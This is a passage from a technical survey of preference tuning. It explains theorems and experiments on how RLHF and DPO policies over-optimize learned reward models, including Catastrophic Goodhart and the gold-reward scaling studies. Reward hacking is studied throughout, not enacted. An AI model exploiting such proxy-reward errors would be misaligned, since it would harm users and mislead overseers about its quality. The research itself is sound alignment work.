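When most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO reverses the order of A and B and lowers the average true reward below its starting point. More comparisons in the same proportions would not help. RLHF with the correct reward can't do worse than the reference policy, because θ = 0, which gives the reference policy, is always an available solution.

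Every answer appears in the data, and the reference policy gives all of them equally often, so good coverage of answers is not enough to protect DPO. The reversal does depend on some pairs appearing more often than others. If the pairs came from the uniform reference policy, the counts would be equal and DPO would rank B first. The risk is greater when developers reuse comparisons of answers that other models wrote.

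Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It relies on the fact that, when the policy class is limited, many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B makes no difference near the reference policy, since θ can only trade one against the other. AuxDPO gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable score and restricts these scores to changes that would not affect RLHF's choice. Take the true rewards and subtract 1 from each, which leaves 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can then split them as follows:

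(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part, which correctly favours B. The extra scores take up the rest, and the developer discards them after training. Because the fit is now perfect, the pair counts no longer matter.

The guarantee applies when β is large, which keeps the policy near its starting point. At β = 1 in this example, AuxDPO would move the policy in the right direction, to θ = −0.5, but only about half as far as the exact RLHF solution, which is about −1.

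AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons across three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 25% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, before tuning. After tuning on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. Such gains would be expected if misspecification had been holding DPO back. But AuxDPO adds two variables for each pair of responses in the training data, and when that data is finite, these variables might also absorb noise in the labels.

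### When people disagree

So far all the judges have shared one true reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines the case where users have different preferences and the aim is to maximize their average satisfaction.

Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and compares answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

P(user picks x over y) = σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

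The number s, which the paper calls β (unrelated to the KL weight), measures how sharply choices follow utilities. If users pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

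The central result is that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

if each user supplies one comparison, however many users there are. For s = 4.6 this is 2.34.

A comparison between two answers reveals little about how strongly a user prefers one of them. Suppose that 18.7% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A has an average utility of 0.187, more than twice the 0.081 of any other answer. The minority picks A 99% of the time, while the majority picks the alternative only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. When these choices are pooled, A has a 50% win rate against every other answer, and all other pairs are ties as well. The data would look the same whichever answer the minority loved, so any method can only guess, and with many answers it will nearly always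 guess wrong.

In the three-way split, this loss is label misspecification. A reward model that scores all answers equally reproduces the pooled choices exactly, so a better network wouldn't help. Every user has answered honestly, but pooled comparisons measure something other than average utility.

RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Another invented case, modelled on the paper's proof, has three answers and s = 4.6:

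| Answer | Utility for 5% of users | Utility for 95% of users | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve C. A wins 5.0% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 5.9% because of its few enthusiasts, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a limit on KL divergence keeps the trained policy from producing C much, which leaves A and B as the main options. RLHF favors B, which has about a quarter of A's average utility. A would beat B about 70% of the time in a direct comparison, but that pair is too rare to affect the fit. In the paper's version of this construction, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with s. DPO has the same distortion because the paper assumes that the policy can take any form.

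An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. Without fitting scores, it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whatever the mix of pairs.

Like DPO's reversed preference, RLHF's exponential failure occurs only when the compared answers are very different from the reference policy's own. The paper does not establish how badly RLHF can fail when these answers come from the reference policy.

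### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a wrong reward by keeping the policy close to where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some kinds of error it can't do this. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

In these proofs, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. Their conclusions depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

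The proof constructs a policy directly. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the share of answers whose proxy reward exceeds t to 10/t, keeping their relative frequencies the same. Since each of these answers scores more than t, they add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. If p is their share under the reference policy, the KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log((10/t) / p)

The table compares a heavy tail, where p = 1/t³, with a light one, where p = e^(−t).

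| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after tuning | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The same gain in proxy reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 with the light tail, but the required divergence shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail, so a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and still be almost identical to the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny. Users would nearly always get the kind of answer the reference policy gives, but one answer in a thousand or ten thousand would have an extremely high proxy reward.

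Raising β doesn't solve the problem. For a heavy-tailed proxy reward, Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum. However, the proof uses only one family of high-scoring policies, and training might find better ones. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The result matters in practice if the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

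If the true reward and the error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. Gans's argument about spurious features helps explain why, since an independent error boosts good and bad answers equally on average. As long as that average boost is finite, the true reward has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model. The error still adds KL divergence, so V is lower than it could be.

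Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues point out that weaker ones can be insufficient. In their counterexample, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with mean zero, and all other answers have no error. Neither the rewards nor the errors are heavy-tailed, and the proxy is right on average at every quality level. But if we keep only answers above a very high proxy score, nearly all of them are mediocre answers with large positive errors, whose true reward never exceeds 1 however high we set the threshold.

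### From worst cases to observed failures

How much these results matter in practice depends on things the proofs leave open, such as the shape of the errors and how much users disagree. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, ordinary chatbot answers and a search for high-scoring strings. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. The best string from the search was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02. Over-optimization still happens in experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors there depend on the true reward, a case their encouraging theorem doesn't cover.

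The distortion bounds are also worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured average satisfaction from held-back ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among chatbot answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much distortion a deployed model has.

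A failure in a real model usually has several possible causes, and an existence proof can't be used to tell which one is responsible. Suppose a model tuned with DPO favours A over B although its judges prefer B. The cause could be the misspecification in Gopalan and colleagues' example, or it could be a few unlucky comparisons. Collecting many more comparisons between A and B would fix the reversal in both cases, so a developer couldn't identify the cause that way. To find out, the developer would have to collect more data with the *same* mix of pairs and see whether the reversal persisted.

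## Proofs about limited data

With a limited number of comparisons, a reward model's scores contain chance errors even if the judges are unbiased and the model can represent the true reward. Even if these errors are small on average, they can do a lot of harm, because training favors the answers with the highest scores. An answer may have a high score because it is good or because chance error raised its score, and chance has a larger effect when judges have rarely compared the answer.

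In an invented example, a prompt has 900 common answers and 100 rare ones. Judges compare each common answer with a fixed benchmark answer 1,600 times, and each rare answer 16 times. The common answers are as good as the benchmark, so their scores should be 0. After m comparisons between equally good answers, the standard error of a score is about 2/√m, which is 0.05 for the common answers and would be 0.5 for equally good rare ones. The highest score among the common answers is typically about 0.16. If the rare answers are equally good, the highest-scoring one typically wins 13 of its 16 comparisons, for a score of 1.5. Even if the rare answers all have true scores of −1, one of them gets the highest score overall about 70% of the time. As with the flattering falsehood in the first section, measured accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one comparison in 900 involves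 a rare answer.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Coverage describes how well the compared answers include those that a policy will produce. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it with a coefficient. For a single prompt it is

C(π) = sum over answers y of π(y)² / π_data(y)

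where π_data(y) is the share of answer y among the compared answers. The coefficient is 1 when the policy gives answers in the same proportions as the data, and a higher value means worse coverage. Suppose the data contain 60% answer A, 39% answer B and 1% answer C.

| Policy | C(π) |
| --- | --- |
| Same proportions as the data | 1 |
| Always A | 1.67 |
| 70% A, 20% B, 10% C | 1.92 |
| Always B | 2.56 |
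| Always C | 100 |

If the best policy always gives A, coverage of the best policy is 1.67. Coverage of all policies is the highest coefficient any policy could have, which is 100 here.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's error in a policy's average score is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error on the data. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average score can be wrong by at most 0.13 for "always A" and by at most 1 for "always C". The error for "always C" reaches 1 if C's score is off by 1 and the other two scores are exact.

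If the data cover the best policy well, its estimated value will be about right, but training can still choose a different policy whose estimated value is much too high. Barla and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO treat the fitted reward as exact, so their guarantees require the data to cover all policies.

### How a pessimistic estimate helps

A pessimistic method lowers each policy's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is, so that with high probability it overestimates no policy's value. It then chooses the policy with the highest lowered estimate. The guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy. The chosen policy's true value is at least its lowered estimate, which is at least the best policy's lowered estimate. If the data cover the best policy well, its lowered estimate is close to its true value, so the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best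 one.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this can determine whether the policy succeeds or fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula. There is no KL penalty, and the policy gives the answer with the highest estimated reward.

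Their example has four answers and three features, with weights −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Answer A has the first two features, B has only the first, C has none, and D has only the second. Judges compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. B is worse than C by 1, but there is still a 27% chance that the judge prefers B in that single comparison. When this happens, the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate sets the first weight as high as the paper's limit on the weights allows. The table shows the resulting scores for n = 10,000, leaving out the small sampling error in the second weight. The pessimistic scores use an illustrative uncertainty penalty of 3 for A and B and 0.03 for D.

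| Answer | True reward | Ordinary estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The ordinary estimate leads to A, which is worse than D by 1. More comparisons between A and B don't help, because they contain no information about the first weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With less data, it might choose C instead of D, but C is worse by only 0.1.

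D never appears in any comparison, but the data cover it well because its reward equals the difference between the rewards of A and B, and judges have compared A with B thousands of times. When a reward model shares features between answers, coverage therefore depends on which features the comparisons test.

More generally, Zhu and colleagues bound the pessimistic method's loss by a multiple of √(d/n) times a measure of how well the data cover the best policy's features. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across the class of problems they consider. But the multiple can be very large, because it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

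Researchers disagree about whether the usual KL penalty already provides this pessimism. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it can, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover, while Barla and colleagues say that standard RLHF and DPO lack pessimism. Whether the penalty provides it depends on where the compared answers came from. The penalty makes an answer less attractive if the reference policy rarely gives it. This is a rough substitute for penalizing uncertainty when the compared answers came from the reference policy. But developers often use answers from other models, and UltraFeedback, for instance, includes answers from GPT-4. An answer can then be common under the reference policy but almost absent from the comparisons, and the KL penalty does little to correct its uncertain score.

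### Low average error can still allow high regret

The example from Zhu and colleagues concerns one way of estimating a reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy, whatever method the developer used to learn the reward. They measure a reward model's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the true reward's range. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy on true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

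They call a data distribution safe, for an error level ε and a regret level L, if *every* reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

Without a penalty, any distribution that includes every possible answer is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt, an answer with regret L can look best only if the reward model misjudges the gap between that answer and the best one by at least L times the reward's range. As a fraction of that range, this adds at least L times the smaller of the two answers' shares to the average error. An average error below L times the rarest answer's share therefore rules out choosing such an answer. If the rarest answer makes up one millionth of the distribution and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below one ten-millionth of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that the general bound, which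 also depends on the share of the rarest case, is tight up to a factor of √2.

No developer could reach such a low error, so a fixed ε of, say, 1% is the more relevant case. The distribution is then unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only answers that together make up less than 1% of the data. A reward model can score all other answers correctly, give these rare answers the highest scores, and still have a low average error.

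Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and the training data can't include many examples of all of them. If there are at least 1/ε such styles, with no answers in common and each with high regret, no data distribution is safe. With ε = 1% and 100 styles, at least one style must make up 1% or less of the data, however the developer chooses it.

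Similar results hold when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the data include every answer and the error is small enough, the trained policy will have lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalized objective. But for any fixed penalty weight, the data distribution is still unsafe if the answers of some worst-case policy are rare enough in it. A separate theorem reaches the same conclusion for standard RLHF with Bradley-Terry labels, a KL penalty and comparisons of the reference policy's own answers. It requires only that, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the reference policy gives with low enough probability.

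The exact solution from the first section helps explain why. Suppose all other answers have a score of 0, and the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability p. For the optimal policy to give it 90% of the time, its score must be β log(9(1 − p)/p). With β = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability under the reference policy | Score needed | Contribution to average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0009 |
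| 1 in a million | 1.60 | 0.0000016 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.98 | 0.000000000003 |

If the bad answer's true reward is also 0, the last column is the reward model's average error. A rarer answer needs a larger scoring error, but that error grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while its effect on the average shrinks almost in proportion to p. Capping the bad answer's score at 1 would help in this example, because the policy would then give the one-in-a-million answer only about 2% of the time.

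These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues describe them as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses, and expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. The theorems also apply whether the average error is above zero because of a small sample, biased labels or a reward model that is too simple. Experiments are needed to show how the loss depends jointly on the number of comparisons and the KL divergence.

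### When DPO needs more data than a reward model

Limited data can also affect RLHF and DPO differently. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows this with answers of only two tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it is a weighted sum of d features in which only k of the weights are nonzero.

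A reward model has to learn only these k weights. A DPO policy also has to account for likely continuations, as the previous section explained, and in this construction their value depends on all d features. DPO therefore has to learn roughly d nonzero weights.

The paper measures the mean squared error in the score differences between the compared answers. Ignoring constants, it is

- at least d/n for DPO, whatever the estimation method;
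- at most about k log(d)/n for a reward learner that may use only k nonzero weights.

For d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.1 and 0.0069, so the reward learner's error is about 14 times smaller.

However, the bound for DPO holds only if n is at least of order d² log(d), which is about 7 million here. With 10,000 comparisons, the figure of 0.1 extrapolates the formula beyond the range the theorem covers. The constrained reward learner is also impractical, because a direct search would have to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ ways of choosing 10 features out of 1,000. A faster method penalizes the absolute size of the weights, but its guarantee is only √(k log(d)/n).

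| Guarantee, ignoring constants | n = 10,000 | n = 7 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, d/n | 0.1 | 0.00014 |
| Reward learner with at most k weights | 0.0069 | 0.00001 |
| Faster reward learner | 0.083 | 0.0031 |

The faster learner's guarantee is better than d/n only when n is below about 14,500, and the bound on DPO holds only with far more comparisons than that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this practical learner beats DPO, though the learner may do better than its guarantee.

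The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. The paper cites evidence that a reward model fitted on frozen features can be effective while using only 4.2% to 7.5% of them. For d = 1,000, this would reduce the advantage from 14 times to between 2 and 3.5 times. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't restrict the number of nonzero weights, and its standard guarantee is d/n, the same as for DPO.

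A small experiment with GPT-2 Large compared the two methods on 1,000 to 9,000 judgements of which answer was better or safer. With fewer comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that sparsity was the reason.

### Assumptions that language models break

All of these theorems simplify preference tuning, in different ways.

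| Result | Main assumptions | How language models differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry labels; reward is a weighted sum of fixed features | Training usually changes the features too |
| Barla and colleagues | Bradley-Terry labels; finite lists of prompts and answers, with nothing shared between them | Far too many possible answers to learn about each separately |
| Fluri and colleagues | Any reward model with low average error is possible | Networks carry over what they learn to similar answers, so some errors are much more likely than others |
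| *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* | Bradley-Terry labels; sparse reward; two-token answers in which the second token repeats the first | Long, varied answers; rewards may not be sparse |

Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to rewards that aren't weighted sums of fixed features, but the extended error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for a pessimistic version of DPO that requires the data to cover only the best policy, but the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word answers, and the square of that number is 10⁶⁰.

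The sparse-reward theorem also requires large samples for real models. With Llama 7B's 4,096 features, the condition on n would require roughly 140 million comparisons, again ignoring constants. Even the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 features according to Liu and colleagues, would need about 4 million.

The Bradley-Terry assumption rules out biased labels and disagreement between judges, so real models can have misspecification error in addition to the losses in these theorems. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the simplifications, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favors overestimated answers whether the reward model is a weighted sum or a deep network.

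### Is poor coverage a form of estimation error?

By the definition of π_labels, the loss from a rarely compared answer is estimation error if unlimited comparisons from the same source would remove it. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, whether the loss qualifies depends on what "the same source" means. If comparisons between B and C make up a fixed share of the data, however small, a large enough dataset will correct the first weight. In the proof, judges compare B with C only once, however large n becomes, so the error never goes away.

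Even with a fixed share, the improvement from more data can be too slow to notice. Suppose one comparison in a million includes a particular bad answer. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has a 90% chance of not including it, and doubling the dataset reduces this only to 82%. To get 16 comparisons that include the answer, the developer would need about 16 million from the same source, or 16 if they asked judges about it directly. A developer who doubled the dataset and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the labels or the model were at fault.

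Asking judges directly about the trained policy's answers takes much less work, and it can reveal biased labels. But if the judges reject the bad answer and retraining fixes the policy, the cause could still be either poor coverage or a model that is too simple. Collecting more data with the original mix of pairs, as in the DPO reversal, could tell them apart, but for very rare answers that could take millions of comparisons.

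## Experiments in which a large model plays the human judge

Telling whether errors come from biased labels or too few labels can take millions of comparisons, far more than anyone would pay people to make, but a language model can supply them cheaply. In the gold-reward design, researchers choose a large reward model as the judge and define its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They use the judge to label comparisons, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and train a policy to maximize the smaller model's score. They then use the judge to score the policy's answers.

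### Why a simulated judge helps with attribution

With a simulated judge, researchers can score any answer, so they can compute V for any policy whose KL divergence they can estimate. They can also approximate the ideal policies in the three-way split, using best-of-N with the judge's scores for π_true and best-of-N with the proxy's scores for π_fit. To approximate π_labels, they can train the proxy on as many comparisons as their budget allows.

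The labels are correct by construction, which removes label misspecification, and researchers can vary model size, data and optimization strength one at a time. Most published experiments measure how the gold reward changes with each of these and don't calculate the three error terms, but these measurements are often enough to find a cause. For example, if more comparisons from the same judge raise the gold reward, some of the loss was estimation error.

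### A score that peaks and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established this design. The judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward (the judge's score) as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers optimized against them with either best-of-N or PPO.

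One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado as "a swirling cloud of swirling air", which raised the proxy reward to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34.

Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward is approximately

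best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the KL weight.) The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when N is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by N = 60,000. Halving b would double both the height of the peak and the distance d at which it occurs.

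The best-of-N formula also predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000, although Gao and colleagues had seen results only up to N = 1,000 when they chose it.

With the amount of data fixed, larger proxies led to higher peaks in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly the same for all proxy sizes while the coefficient b shrank, so the main benefit of a larger proxy was that the policy could be optimized further against it before gold reward fell. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

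More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues then checked whether the small datasets had simply given the proxies too few training steps:

| Training data for the proxy | Loss on held-out comparisons (chance = 0.693) |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
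| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two rows use the same judge and the same number of training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially, which is very direct evidence of estimation error.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. This similarity matches the ambiguity in the worked example of the three-way split, where a stronger penalty and an unfinished training run gave the same policy.

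KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, yet reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Why the score turns down

Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy reward c, the average gold reward is

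c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. The proxy overstates the gain, but choosing higher-scoring answers never lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data, for which the relation between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this is true of all the lengths in its data.

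*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a fall in true reward. If all possible answers to a prompt are ranked by proxy reward, the average true reward at each rank forms a curve. The average true reward from best-of-N is a weighted average of this curve, and the weight shifts to the top ranks as N grows. At N = 64, about half of the weight is on the top 1%. Best-of-N can therefore get worse as N grows only if the curve falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked answers have lower true reward on average than answers ranked below them.

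Whether the true reward falls as N grows depends on the reward model's errors. If the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it, normally distributed errors never cause a fall, errors with exponential tails lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors eventually return best-of-N to the quality of a random answer. Normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random answer if they are largest for bad answers, because the top ranks fill with bad answers that had large positive errors. Limited data could produce errors of this kind if judges rarely see the strangest bad answers.

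Gui and colleagues also looked at 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. With so few answers per prompt, the test couldn't have detected a fall that begins at N = 1,000.

If the fall comes from unfamiliar answers, new comparisons of the policy's own answers should reduce it. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning can be used to predict roughly by how much. If training is split into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a new proxy and the same a and b, the total gain is higher by b × d × log k than with a single round. Each additional round therefore helps less than the one before.

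Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Those proxies had both more data and more relevant data, so the improvement can't be attributed to relevance alone.

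### Two reward models from one set of human labels

The Anthropic experiment from the first section, which trained two reward models on separate halves of one preference dataset, applies a similar idea to human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that two 52-billion-parameter reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for tuning scored the policy higher than the other did. In further runs, larger reward models were more robust.

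A bias shared by all the labels would raise both scores, so the gap between them reflects reward that the policy gained from the peculiarities of one sample. The gap can miss some estimation error, though. If neither half of the data contains a strange kind of answer, two models built from the same pretrained network may overrate it in the same way. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in correlated ways, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the score is right.

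### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than the ones in the dataset.

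As β fell and the KL divergence rose, this win rate first improved and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

With a small β, most runs performed best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Memorizing repeated examples can't explain such an early decline, since the model had seen each comparison at most once. Rafailov and colleagues propose that the comparisons leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, the reference policy gives them equally often, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between A and B, with one win each. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A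 policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each 0.01% of the time and C otherwise, even though the data contain no evidence about whether C is any good.

In a small simulation with short sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for the summary results. The attribution is also weaker than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because people supplied the labels and GPT-4 evaluated the results. Part of the decline could come from differences between the labelers' preferences and GPT-4's.

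### What a million comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, every possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The policy learns from M comparisons and may move at most a KL divergence of K from a reference policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

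σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Ignoring constants and p, this is √min(log M, K). Two separate arguments prove the bound.

The first concerns K. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen answer is a random draw from the normal distribution. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

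The second concerns M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy with access to all their rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. This bound grows slowly with M because very high values are rare in a normal distribution.

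Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the bound. They choose about √(2M) answers and use the comparisons to rank them all against each other. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant answers and picks the highest-ranked one. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

The table shows how slowly the bound grows when data are the limiting factor, for p = 1 and σ = 1.

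| Comparisons M | Increase in √log M over M = 1,000 | Upper bound on the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | – | 3.90 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 4.45 |
| 100,000 | 29% | 4.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 41% | 5.39 |

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. If K is the smaller of the two terms, additional comparisons don't raise the bound. Best-of-64, for example, has a KL divergence of about 3.2, which limits the gain to 2.5 however much data there is. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. In practice nobody knows p, so developers can use this rule to guide how K grows but not to calculate its value.

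The theory predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues observed a fall. It assumes that the proxy reward is the *expected* gold reward of an answer, given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. Ordinary reward models don't have this property, because they are fitted by maximum likelihood, which doesn't account for how often a winning record is due to luck. In an earlier example, a rare answer won 13 of 16 comparisons and got a score of 1.5, although it was no better than the benchmark. If most answers with that record are lucky, its expected reward is much closer to average.

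The experiments used ordinary reward models, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They repeated the test with the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. Neither method trains a policy, so failed policy training can't explain the results.

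They then fitted four formulas, each with two free constants, to the peaks. The table gives the share of variation each formula explains for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels, method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
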